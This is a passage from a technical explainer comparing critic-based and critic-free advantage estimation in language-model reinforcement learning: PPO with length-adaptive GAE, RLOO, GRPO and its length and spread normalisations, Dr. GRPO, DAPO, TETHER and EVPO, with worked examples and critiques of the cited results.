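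*VAPO*, from the same company, ByteDance, added length-adaptive GAE. With λ fixed at 0.95, the weights on the residuals add up to about 20, so the estimate looks roughly 20 tokens ahead whether the answer has 50 tokens or 10,000. *VAPO* makes that distance proportional to the answer's length $l$:

$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda} = \alpha l, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}$$

With α at 0.05, the distance is 5% of the answer. λ is 0.8 for 100 tokens, 0.95 for 400 and 0.998 for 10,000.

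Both studies trained the same base model and removed some of the remedies one at a time. *VAPO* also included four changes unrelated to the critic's predictions, such as a different clipping range.

| Version | AIME score in Yuan and colleagues | AIME score in *VAPO* |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5.6 | 5 |
| Full method | 41.9 | 60 |
| Without value pretraining | not reported | 11 |
| Without separate λ values | 29.4 | 33 |
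| Without length-adaptive λ | not part of the method | 45 |

In *VAPO*, removing value pretraining lowered the score the most, by 49 points, and the answers collapsed as they had under ordinary PPO. Removing the other two remedies, one at a time, lowered it by 27 and 15 points. The three losses add up to more than the full method's gain over PPO, so the remedies must partly depend on one another. The full method scored 60 to 61 in three separate runs.

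The introduction to Yuan and colleagues' paper reports a rise in AIME score from 5.6 to 49.0, but the higher score comes from runs that allowed 16,000 tokens instead of 8,000. With the limit kept at 8,000, the score rose to 41.9. The version without separate λ values scored the same as the run in which both were 1, so its lower score than the full method may come from a noisy policy update rather than from training the critic with λ at 0.95. *VAPO* tests the critic's side more directly, since it attributes the 27-point loss to the reward signal fading before it reached early tokens.

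Length-adaptive GAE restores less of that signal to the policy's update than its description suggests. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) show in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that the actual reward's weight in the first token's advantage approaches $e^{-1/\alpha}$ as the answer gets longer. With *VAPO*'s α of 0.05, this is about two parts in a billion. The first token's advantage still depends almost entirely on the critic's predictions, but these are spread over the next 5% of the answer instead of the next 20 tokens. In a long solution, that may be enough text for those predictions to reflect the effect of a reasoning step. Wei and colleagues also tested larger values of α, which rely less on the critic. The reward's weight is at least about 14% at α = 0.5 and about 51% at α = 1.5.

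## Replacing the critic with other samples

When λ is 1, a critic's prediction serves only as a baseline, and a baseline does not require training a second model. The value of a prompt is the average reward of the policy's answers to it, so averaging the scores of several sampled answers gives an estimate of it. *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2019) applied this idea to REINFORCE, computing each sample's baseline from the rewards of the other samples for the same input.

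### Leave-one-out baselines

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, tested this estimator in RLHF under the name REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO). With $K$ answers to a prompt and scores $r_1, \dots, r_K$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = r_i - b_i, \qquad b_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

For the four answers about the blue sky, the calculation looks like this.

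| Answer | Score | Mean of the other three | RLOO advantage | Score minus the mean of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.333 | 1.667 | 1.25 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.833 | −0.333 | −0.25 |
| D | −0.5 | 1.167 | −1.667 | −1.25 |

RLOO leaves out the answer's own score because a baseline that depends on the sampled answer can change the average gradient. The last column breaks this rule, since the mean of 0.75 includes every answer. In this case the damage is trivial. The $K$ scores add up to $r_i + (K-1)b_i$, so with $\bar{r}$ for their mean,

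$$r_i - \bar{r} = r_i - \frac{r_i + (K-1)\,b_i}{K} = \frac{K-1}{K}\,(r_i - b_i)$$

With four answers, every advantage shrinks to three-quarters of its RLOO value. The direction of the update stays the same, so a slightly higher learning rate makes up the difference. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) derives the matching result for right-or-wrong rewards, where the average gradient with $K$ answers is $(K-1)/K$ times the gradient of the prompt's success rate.

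The mean of a few scores is a noisy estimate of the expected reward. If a prompt's scores have variance $\sigma^2$, the RLOO advantage has variance $\sigma^2 K/(K-1)$, compared with $\sigma^2$ for an exact baseline. The variance is therefore twice as high with two answers per prompt, a third higher with four, and less than 2% higher with 64. The policy also trains on all of these answers, so the baseline needs no extra samples. But at a fixed batch size, more answers per prompt means fewer prompts. A batch of 512 answers covers 512 prompts with one answer each but only 128 with four.

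ReMax, another critic-free method, generates one extra answer per prompt and uses its reward as the baseline. According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, the policy usually writes this answer greedily, taking the most probable token at every step:

$$b(x) = r(x, \bar{y}), \qquad \bar{y}_t = \arg\max_{v}\, \pi_\theta(v \mid x, \bar{y}_{<t})$$

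The greedy answer does not depend on the sampled one, so the gradient stays unbiased. If the greedy answer about the sky scored 1.2, the advantages of A, B, C and D would be 0.8, −0.2, −0.7 and −1.7. A greedy answer can score well above or below the policy's average, which is 0.75 here if the four samples are typical, and that gap leaves some avoidable noise in the gradient. Ahmadian and colleagues chose to study RLOO because it uses every generated answer for training.

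### A test against PPO

Ahmadian and colleagues argued that PPO solves problems that are mostly absent in RLHF. PPO's critic and clipping guard against noisy, destructive updates, which are common when a policy starts from random parameters. RLHF starts from a fine-tuned language model that is already competent, so they expected less noise and less reason to accept a critic's bias to reduce that noise.

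They trained Pythia-6.9B on Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation data, and both Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B on the HH-RLHF dialogue comparisons. In the first set of runs, they varied parts of PPO. The reward fell steadily as they lowered λ from 1 to 0.95, 0.5 and 0, which made PPO rely more on the critic's later predictions. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and turning it off for both the policy and the critic did no harm.

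PPO without clipping and probability ratios, and with λ set to 1, becomes what they call vanilla policy gradient, in which a critic supplies a baseline at every token. Their version of REINFORCE drops the critic, treats the whole answer as one action, and uses a running average of past rewards as its baseline. The comparison also included DPO and RAFT, which fine-tunes on the best of several samples.

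For 1,000 test prompts, GPT-4 judged each model's output against the dataset's summary or, for dialogue, the answer that labelers had preferred. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama | Mean answer length, Llama dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four answers | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 | 60.6 tokens |
| RLOO, two answers | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 | 58.6 tokens |
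| RAFT, four answers | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 | 62.4 tokens |
| RAFT, two answers | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 | 52.8 tokens |
| REINFORCE, running average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 | 47.2 tokens |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 | 39.1 tokens |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 | 16.5 tokens |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 | 104.4 tokens |

The critic helped very little in these runs. REINFORCE, which used a single running average as the baseline for all prompts, did at least as well as vanilla policy gradient, which used a learned prediction for every token. Switching from the running average to RLOO with two answers per prompt added 3.5 to 9.7 points, though some of that gain may come from the extra answers rather than the better baseline.

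RLOO also used its samples more efficiently than RAFT. With two answers per prompt, it roughly matched or exceeded the reward RAFT earned with four. When Ahmadian and colleagues added random noise to the reward model's scores, RAFT's reward dropped much further than RLOO's. RAFT trains only on the top-ranked answer for each prompt, so an error that changes which answer ranks first replaces its only training example for that prompt, whereas the same error only shifts RLOO's advantages. A larger KL penalty also hurt RAFT more than RLOO.

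Smaller differences in the table are weak evidence. With 1,000 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points from sampling alone, so RLOO's lead over DPO on Llama dialogue is uncertain. On Pythia dialogue, two answers per prompt even gave a higher win rate than four.

A more serious problem is that the PPO run on Llama dialogue in *Back to Basics* had probably gone wrong. PPO's answers averaged 16.5 tokens, about a quarter of the length of RLOO's, and few requests for help can be answered well in one short sentence. PPO also finished almost 30 points behind DPO, whereas Xu and colleagues, who tuned PPO carefully, found it ahead of DPO with a similar model on the same kind of data. PPO's 32-point deficit to RLOO on dialogue is therefore poor evidence about what a well-trained critic can do. The 10-point gap on summaries is more credible, since PPO scored about as well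 as DPO on that task.

Ahmadian and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not check GPT-4's verdicts against human ones or study over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the answers get worse. A method that raises the score faster may make the answers worse sooner. Their strongest finding is therefore the modest one that a simple method without a critic can train a 7-billion-parameter model on human preferences to produce good answers.

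### Group relative policy optimization

The Chinese company DeepSeek reached a similar design while training a model for mathematics. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which keeps PPO's clipped update and takes its advantages from a group of $G$ answers to the same question:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

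The four scores for the sky prompt have a population standard deviation of 0.901. Dividing 1.25, 0.25, −0.25 and −1.25 by it gives advantages of 1.387, 0.277, −0.277 and −1.387. The sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of the squared deviations by $G-1$ instead of $G$, would give 1.201 and 0.240 for A and B. Implementations also add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when all the scores in a group are identical.

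*DeepSeekMath* gives two reasons for dropping the critic. The critic requires extra memory and computation, and it is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last one receives a score. The paper adds that a group baseline suits reward models, which are trained on comparisons between answers to the same question. These comparisons determine only the differences between those answers' scores, so a reward model may score every answer to one question higher than every answer to another even if the answers are no better. Subtracting the group mean removes such offsets.

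DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K and MATH, sampling 64 answers per question and scoring them with a learned reward model. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, and from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH, a Chinese benchmark that the reinforcement learning data did not cover. These figures compare the model before and after this training, so they are evidence that GRPO works, but not that it works better than PPO.

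The policy was updated only once per batch of samples. At the time of each update, the current policy was still the one that had generated the samples, so all probability ratios equalled 1 and clipping had no effect. The algorithm behind these results was therefore REINFORCE with a group baseline, plus a KL term and two normalising divisions. Dividing by the spread of the scores and by the length of each answer changes what the algorithm optimises.

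### Dividing by the spread

For right-or-wrong rewards, Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out the effect of the first division exactly. Suppose $k$ of the $G$ answers are right. Let $\bar{s}_+$ be the average gradient of the log-probability over the right answers and $\bar{s}_-$ the average over the wrong ones. Leaving aside clipping, the KL term and the division by length, the GRPO update for the prompt is

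$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Without the division, the multiplier is $\sigma^2$. Both versions move the policy towards the right answers and away from the wrong ones, but they weight prompts differently.

| Group of eight answers | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer | Multiplier with division | Multiplier without division |
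|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 right, 4 wrong | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 7 right, 1 wrong | 0.378 | −2.646 | 0.331 | 0.109 |
| 8 right | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

GRPO's update is largest for evenly split prompts, even though dividing by the spread raises the 7–1 group's multiplier from 44% of the even group's to 66%. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes GRPO as giving the most weight to prompts that are almost decided and very little to evenly split ones. That description is true of the single wrong answer in the 7–1 group, whose advantage of −2.646 is the largest in magnitude in the table, but not of the update as a whole.

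Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards changes the training objective from the average success rate to, for large groups, the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is a prompt's success rate. The slope of that function is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2.0 at a success rate of 50% and 4.6 at 5% or 95%. A one-point improvement on a very hard or very easy prompt can therefore count about 2.3 times as much as one on a prompt with a 50% success rate, an effect researchers call difficulty bias.

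Small groups weaken the effect. When the success rate is 5%, about 66% of groups of eight contain no right answer, so they produce no update. Averaged over all groups, the ratio falls from 2.3 to about 1.3. Bay and Yearick calculate that a prompt with a 50% success rate needs 11 answers for its average update to reach 95% of the size it would have in a large group, and a prompt with a 5% success rate needs 69.

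They also applied their formulas to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates. The division raised the easiest and hardest problems' share of the total gradient from 13.9% to 24.7%. With eight samples per group, 44% of groups would be all correct or all incorrect and so provide no learning signal.

Whether the bias is harmful depends on what the developer wants. Lambert points out that a question with only one or two right answers in the group may be the one worth learning from, and removing the division gives it less influence. In a simulation of 6,000 prompts, each reduced to a single adjustable probability, Bay and Yearick found that GRPO improved performance on the hardest prompts, while the version without the division stalled on them. A real model shares its parameters across all prompts, so the simulation isn't enough to tell which version trains better.

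When a reward model gives continuous scores, dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify small differences. Suppose four answers score 1.01, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.99. GRPO gives the first an advantage of 1.414 and the last −1.414, the same as if the scores had been 2, 1, 1 and 0. If the differences of 0.01 are errors in the reward model, the policy trains on noise as strongly as it would on real differences in quality. RLOO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, would give the first and last answers advantages of only about ±0.013. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, also notes that dividing by a small standard deviation can make the gradients unstable.

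### Dividing by length

GRPO also divides each answer's summed token loss by the answer's length before averaging over answers. Lambert notes that this step comes from common practice in programming PPO, not from the derivation of the policy gradient. Its effect depends on the sign of the advantage. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each of its tokens gets a weight of −0.01 when the answer has 100 tokens and −0.001 when it has 1,000, so the policy can reduce the penalty per token by making wrong answers longer. Among right answers, tokens in shorter ones get more positive weight.

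This explains why descriptions of the bias seem to disagree. *What Broke & Why* says GRPO favours longer wrong answers, while *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey that has since been updated, says that dividing by length may favour shorter outputs. The first claim is right for answers with negative advantages, and the second for answers with positive advantages.

Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right", is a 2025 correction that removes both divisions. Its advantage is the score minus the group mean, as in the last column of the RLOO table, so it differs from RLOO's only by the factor $(G-1)/G$. It divides every answer's summed loss by the same constant, typically the maximum number of tokens allowed, instead of by the answer's length. DAPO, another GRPO variant, divides the summed loss of the whole batch by the total number of tokens in it.

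For example, a batch might consist of a right answer with 100 tokens and an advantage of +1, and a wrong answer with 400 tokens and an advantage of −1. The limit is 1,000 tokens.

| Averaging method | Weight of each token in the right answer | Weight of each token in the wrong answer | Total weight of the right answer | Total weight of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within each answer (GRPO) | 0.005 | −0.00125 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
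| Over all tokens in the batch (DAPO) | 0.002 | −0.002 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| By a fixed constant (Dr. GRPO) | 0.0005 | −0.0005 | 0.05 | −0.2 |

The last two methods produce the same balance between the answers, and a change in learning rate would make them identical for this batch. They differ when lengths change. If the wrong answer grew to 800 tokens, averaging within each answer would halve the weight of that answer's tokens. Averaging over the batch would lower the weight of every token, including those in the right answer, from 0.002 to about 0.0011. The fixed constant would leave all the weights unchanged.

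Only dividing by a fixed constant reproduces the policy gradient exactly, because the derivation adds up the tokens' gradients without dividing by anything random. Averaging over all tokens comes close in a large batch, where the total token count varies little from one batch to the next. The approximation is worse when the program splits a batch into small pieces to save memory and averages within each piece. Lambert warns that this can even reverse the balance between long and short answers, and concludes that the best choice depends on the training setup.

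### One advantage for every token

RLOO and GRPO give every token the advantage of the whole answer, whatever the divisor. Under RLOO, all of answer A's tokens get 1.667, whether or not they helped. The resulting errors cancel over many samples but add noise to each update. Longer answers contain more tokens that made no difference, so the noise grows with length.

*DeepSeekMath* tried a compromise that scores each reasoning step with a separate reward model. It normalises the step scores by the mean and standard deviation of all steps in the group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. Suppose one solution has step scores of 0.9 and 0.2 and another has 0.6 and 0.7. The normalised scores are 1.18 and −1.57 for the first solution and 0 and 0.39 for the second. Tokens in the first solution's opening step get an advantage of 1.18 − 1.57 = −0.39,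 although that step scored highest of all. Credit varies within an answer, but a bad step still lowers the advantage of good steps before it. The method also needs a model that can judge partial solutions, which ordinary preference data do not supply.

### The value-gradient hypothesis

Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, propose that training without a critic assigns credit more finely than the shared advantage suggests. Their argument concerns how gradients travel through a transformer, the usual architecture of a language model. At each token the network computes a list of numbers called a hidden state, and a mechanism called attention lets later tokens draw on earlier hidden states. Backpropagation follows the same links in reverse. With a shared advantage $\hat{A}$, the signal that reaches the hidden state $h_t$ is

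$$c_t = \hat{A}\,\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\partial h_t} + \hat{A}\sum_{k>t} \frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})}{\partial h_t}$$

The first term concerns the current token, and the sum concerns that token's effect on later ones. The signal therefore differs from token to token even though all tokens share the same advantage.

Asadulaev and colleagues first consider an idealised model whose outputs vary smoothly and contain added random noise. They show that the backward signal in this model equals, on average, the gradient of the value, which describes how a small change in the current state would change the expected reward. This would give the actor information that normally comes from a critic. With real text, part of the signal is missing because gradients cannot pass through the random choice of a token. They bound the missing part by a constant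 times $\sqrt{H_t/\log|V|}$, where $H_t$ is the entropy of the next-token probabilities, a measure of the model's uncertainty, and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. With 128,000 tokens, the square root is 0.09 at an entropy of 0.1 and 0.41 at an entropy of 2, so the approximation should be best where the model is nearly certain of the next token.

The theory also predicts that reinforcement learning will help most when a model transmits a strong value signal and can already produce some answers that are better than its average. Asadulaev and colleagues tested this on 20 checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-2 1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters. The task was to copy a label (A, B, C or D) from the prompt, and the reward was the probability that the model gave to the correct label. Each checkpoint received 10 to 30 GRPO updates. The predicted benefit had a rank correlation of about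 0.60 with the actual gain in reward.

This is weak support for a claim about credit assignment. Asadulaev and colleagues themselves call the setup partly "toy-like", and the reward depended on a single answer token, so there was no long answer over which to distribute credit. Part of the prediction may also rest on a simpler effect. Their measure of available improvement is

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\alpha R}\big] - \mathbb{E}[R]$$

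where $R$ is the reward and α is a positive constant. For small α, this is approximately α/2 times the variance of the reward, and Razin and colleagues had already shown that low reward variance slows training. The links through attention are no proof either, because supervised fine-tuning sends gradients through the same links without any reward to assign. A more telling test would use long answers in which researchers know which steps earned the reward, and check whether the backward signal is stronger at those steps.

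## Deciding whether a critic is worth its cost

Dropping the critic removes the need to train and store a second large model, but the policy then has to sample several answers to each prompt, and every token in an answer gets the same advantage. A critic can provide a baseline for a single answer and adjust it from token to token. Sampling more answers also makes the gradient less noisy, so the choice depends on whether the same resources improve the policy more when used for a critic or for a larger batch.

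In *LE CRITIQUE*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) trained policies of about 4 billion parameters on servers with eight GPUs each. Adding a critic raised the number of servers by two, from two to four, three to five or four to six, depending on the task. One copy of the critic trained while another made predictions, so that the policy's updates did not have to wait for the critic's.

Groups also add delay, because the program can't compute a group's advantages until its slowest answer is finished. Suppose 95% of answers take one minute and the rest take ten. A single answer takes 1.45 minutes on average, but a group of 16 contains at least one slow answer 56% of the time and takes about 6 minutes on average. An asynchronous system can do other work in the meantime, but the policy may have changed by the time the system trains on the finished answers.

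*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids the wait by using a critic and one answer per prompt. Wei and colleagues list it among several recent critic-based methods with strong results, but object that such comparisons typically use a single batch size (128 in this case), so they can't show whether a method without a critic would catch up with more samples.

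### Alignment and noise

Wei and colleagues compare methods by the direction of their gradient estimates, since common optimisers such as AdamW largely cancel out differences in the gradient's size. Let $g$ be the true gradient, $\hat g$ the estimate from one answer and $\hat g_B$ the average over a batch of $B$ answers. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two quantities then describe an estimator:

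$$c = \cos\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat g],\, g\big), \qquad \nu = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat g)}{\|\mathbb{E}[\hat g]\|^2}$$

The alignment $c$ measures whether the estimate points the right way on average, and the noise scale $\nu$ measures how much individual estimates scatter. The expected cosine between a batch's gradient and the true one is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos(\hat g_B, g)\big] \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

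A larger batch shrinks $\nu/B$, but the cosine cannot exceed $c$. Subtracting a group mean only rescales the average gradient, so this baseline has an alignment of 1. A critic lowers the alignment if the advantages rely on its inaccurate later predictions. The numbers below are invented to show how the two effects combine.

| Estimator | Alignment | Noise scale | Cosine at batch 100 | Cosine at batch 10,000 | Cosine at batch 100,000 |
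|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group mean | 1.00 | 4,000 | 0.16 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Critic, heavy reliance | 0.80 | 1,000 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Critic, light reliance | 0.95 | 2,500 | 0.19 | 0.85 | 0.94 |

Setting two of these curves equal gives the batch size at which the group mean overtakes the critic:

$$B^{*} = \frac{c_{\text{critic}}^2\,\nu_{\text{group}} - c_{\text{group}}^2\,\nu_{\text{critic}}}{c_{\text{group}}^2 - c_{\text{critic}}^2}$$

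Here the curves cross at about 4,300 answers with heavy reliance on the critic and 11,400 with light reliance. If the critic's alignment were also 1, the curves would never cross, but their difference would become negligible in large batches.

A critic should be more useful for longer answers. When the total reward lies between 0 and 1, Wei and colleagues show that the variance of plain REINFORCE is at most $CH$, where $H$ is the number of actions and $C$ bounds the average squared length of one action's log-probability gradient. Because this is only an upper bound, it can't predict the answer length at which one method overtakes another.

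They tested the model on two simulated control tasks, Pendulum and the more complex HalfCheetah, where about two million sampled episodes gave a nearly exact gradient. The formula predicted the measured cosines with a median error of 0.015 on Pendulum and 0.003 on HalfCheetah. In HalfCheetah, the noise scale of the group-mean estimator rose from 144 for episodes of 5 actions to 4,032 for episodes of 200. PPO's alignment was always lower than the group mean's, but its noise scale was lower in only 66 of 90 comparisons, so in some cases the critic worsened both alignment and noise scale.

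### More than 1,200 training runs

Wei and colleagues trained policies more than 1,200 times, including 96 runs with language models. PPO and GRPO used the same rule to update the policy but computed advantages differently. For the mathematics tasks, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,000 problems, with answers of up to 4,096 tokens. In the terminal tasks, Qwen3.5-4B worked in a command line for up to 64 turns, and hidden tests scored the final state of the machine.

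PPO used length-adaptive GAE, in which a larger α makes the advantages depend less on the critic. Each score is an average over either five mathematics benchmarks or two terminal benchmarks.

| Task | Batch size | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
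| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | not tested | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | not tested | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | not tested | 39.1 | 38.5 |

The best version of PPO led GRPO by 2.7 points at a batch size of 4 and by 1.9 points at 16. GRPO beat the PPO version that relied most on its critic and tied with the other two PPO versions at batch sizes of 1,024 and above. In the terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at the smaller batch sizes, and all three methods tied at 2,048.

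The control tasks followed the same pattern. On Pendulum, GRPO overtook PPO with α = 0.1 at a batch size of 4 when episodes had 5 actions, 256 when they had 25, and 65,536 when they had 200. In HalfCheetah with 200 actions, PPO with a larger α still led at the largest batch size. PPO with λ = 1, which uses the critic only as a baseline, scored within 0.004 (on a scale from 0 to 1) of PPO with α = 1.5 at every batch size. So nearly all of the critic's benefit in these tasks came from a better baseline, which adds no bias.

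In the terminal tasks, PPO with a batch size of 128 matched GRPO with a batch size of 512 while using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. When both used a batch size of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO with 18–29% less computation per run, so a critic would save computation there only if it allowed a substantially smaller batch.

The GPU-hours leave out pretraining the critic, which took about 50 hours for the terminal tasks. Including it raises PPO's total to about 141 hours, still less than half of GRPO's, and several runs can share one pretrained critic. The omission matters more in mathematics at the smallest batch size, where pretraining the critic used 3,200 answers, as many as the policy trained on in the whole run. GRPO was also at a disadvantage there because it had only two answers per problem. With right-or-wrong rewards, on average at least half of such pairs get the same score and contribute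 nothing.

The terminal results come from one training run per setting, and their error bars show only the variation across repeated evaluations. Each language task used a single small starting model, and the actor's learning rate stayed the same at every batch size, although the best rate may depend on how noisy the gradient is. The evidence for a crossover is convincing because the crossover appears in very different tasks, but the batch sizes where it occurs will not carry over to other models.

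### Critics that see what the policy can't

In these language tasks, the critic could also see information hidden from the policy. In mathematics, this was the reference answer and a worked solution, and in the terminal tasks it was the grading tests and the target state. Venkatraman and colleagues state a sufficient condition for using such information $z$ in a baseline without biasing the gradient. Given the text so far, $z$ must be statistically independent of the next token. The policy's probabilities for that token are then the same whatever $z$ is, and the usual argument for baselines still holds:

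$$\mathbb{E}\big[b(s_t, z)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) \mid s_t\big] = 0$$

A reference answer written in advance meets this condition. The other answers to the same prompt and their rewards also meet it, because the policy samples each answer independently. Later tokens in the same answer, the answer's reward and any feedback on it do not meet the condition, because they can depend on the token in question.

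Suppose the next token is either "a", which earns a reward of 1, or "b", which earns 0, each with probability 0.5. The gradient for the logit of "a" is a quarter of the advantage of "a" minus the advantage of "b". A critic that predicts 0.9 before the token is chosen gives advantages of 0.1 and −0.9, which produce the correct gradient, 0.25. A critic that sees the token first might predict 1.2 after "a" and −0.2 after "b". The advantages would be −0.2 and 0.2, and the gradient would be −0.1, which would make the better token less likely.

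The condition guarantees an unbiased gradient only when λ is 1, because a lower λ can add bias whether or not the critic receives hidden information.

Venkatraman and colleagues tested the idea with λ set to 1 on three kinds of task: short reasoning puzzles, predicting a program's inputs or outputs, and Sudoku played one cell at a time. The critic received the correct answer in the puzzles, the solved grid in Sudoku, and the other three answers to the same prompt, with their rewards, in the program task. In every setting, training reward was higher with this critic than with an ordinary critic or, where tested, a group-mean baseline. The gain over an ordinary critic was largest in Sudoku, where judging a partly filled grid otherwise requires solving much of it. On the program task and Sudoku, the ordinary critic did worse than the group mean.

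These comparisons matched the number of answers but not the computation, and the runs with a critic used 50–100% more servers than the group-mean runs. The results are also averages of two or three runs and measure reward during training instead of performance on new problems.

Wei and colleagues found less benefit from hidden information in mathematics. At the last token, a critic that saw the solution explained 97% of the variance in rewards, compared with 53% for one that did not, but the two critics led to test scores within 0.3 points of each other. Near the start of an answer, their predictions were almost equally good, so the solution may have helped mainly when there were few tokens left to credit. Wei and colleagues did not make this comparison for the terminal tasks, so PPO's lead there might depend on access to the tests. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026)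 also gives its critic hidden information.

### Mixing the two baselines

A critic is usually least reliable at the start of training, when a group mean already works. TETHER, also from Venkatraman and colleagues, mixes the two:

$$b_{i,t} = (1-\rho)\, b_i^{\text{LOO}} + \rho\, V(s_{i,t})$$

where $b_i^{\text{LOO}}$ is RLOO's leave-one-out mean. The weight $\rho$ starts at 0, and after each batch the program moves it towards the value that would have predicted that batch's rewards best. The new weight applies only to the next batch. If it applied to the batch used to calculate it, each answer's baseline would depend on that answer's own reward.

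A weighted average of the group mean and the critic's estimate can be more accurate than either alone. Suppose the group mean has an average squared error of 0.03, the critic has 0.02, and their errors are independent and average zero. The weighted average then has its lowest average squared error, 0.012, when the critic's weight is 0.6.

TETHER beat an ordinary critic on all four tasks. It also beat the group mean on the reasoning puzzles and formal proofs, matched it on the program task and did worse in Sudoku. Surprisingly, $\rho$ settled at its highest value in Sudoku, where the ordinary critic had done worst. Venkatraman and colleagues suspect that the critic became useful later in training, but that relying on it from the start had already set the policy back. TETHER reduces that risk but doesn't save computation, since it needs a full critic as well as groups of answers.

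Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, switch between the baselines instead. For each prompt, their program calculates the critic's explained variance over a group of answers. If it is positive, the critic provides the baseline, and otherwise the group mean does. Let $P_A$ be the variance of the critic's errors, $P_B$ the variance of the true values across states and $R$ the remaining randomness in the reward. If the critic's errors are independent of that randomness, then

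$$\text{explained variance} = \frac{P_B - P_A}{P_B + R}$$

so it is positive exactly when the critic's errors vary less than the values it is trying to predict. Calculating it within one prompt makes the test stricter, because a critic that only distinguishes easy prompts from hard ones then has an explained variance of zero.

But explained variance doesn't reflect a constant error. The four scores for the sky prompt have a variance of 0.81. If the critic's predictions were all 1.0 too high, its explained variance would stay the same, but the average squared advantage would rise by 1.0, which makes the gradient noisier. TETHER's fit would include this error because it uses the squared error itself.

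The table gives the highest success rate each method reached on two grid-based games, an online shopping simulation and mathematics problems.

| Method | Sokoban | FrozenLake | WebShop | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.9% | 13.3% | 2.5% | 33.2% |
| PPO | 31.4% | 61.1% | 25.2% | 37.3% |
| GRPO | 15.6% | 23.4% | 14.3% | 37.9% |
| DAPO | 16.2% | 20.7% | 12.7% | 38.5% |
| EVPO | 60.4% | 68.4% | 30.3% | 41.6% |

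Pan and colleagues also varied the switching threshold from −0.2 to 0.2, and zero worked best. In another experiment, they added random noise to a trained critic's predictions, and the policy's performance fell as the noise increased, which is direct evidence that an inaccurate critic harms the policy.

The size of EVPO's lead is less certain. Each score comes from 32 test queries with 16 attempts at each, so EVPO's 3.1-point lead over DAPO in mathematics is equivalent to solving one more query. The paper proves that using the better baseline at each step gives advantages with lower variance, but this does not support its conclusion that EVPO never underperforms either fixed choice, because lower variance does not guarantee a better policy after many updates. The proof also assumes exact explained variance, but the program estimates it from the same rewards it trains on. The choice of baseline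 therefore depends on each answer's own reward, which can bias the gradient.

### Critics that write before they predict

A better critic would make switching less necessary, but a larger one may not be better. *Bringing Value Models Back* trained ordinary critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of a fixed 8-billion-parameter policy. Their errors were similar at every size and varied widely between repeated runs. The paper argues that a single pass through a network of fixed depth allows too little step-by-step computation for some value functions. The theoretical result behind this argument shows that such value functions exist for specially constructed problems, but it doesn't establish whether ordinary mathematics problems have them.

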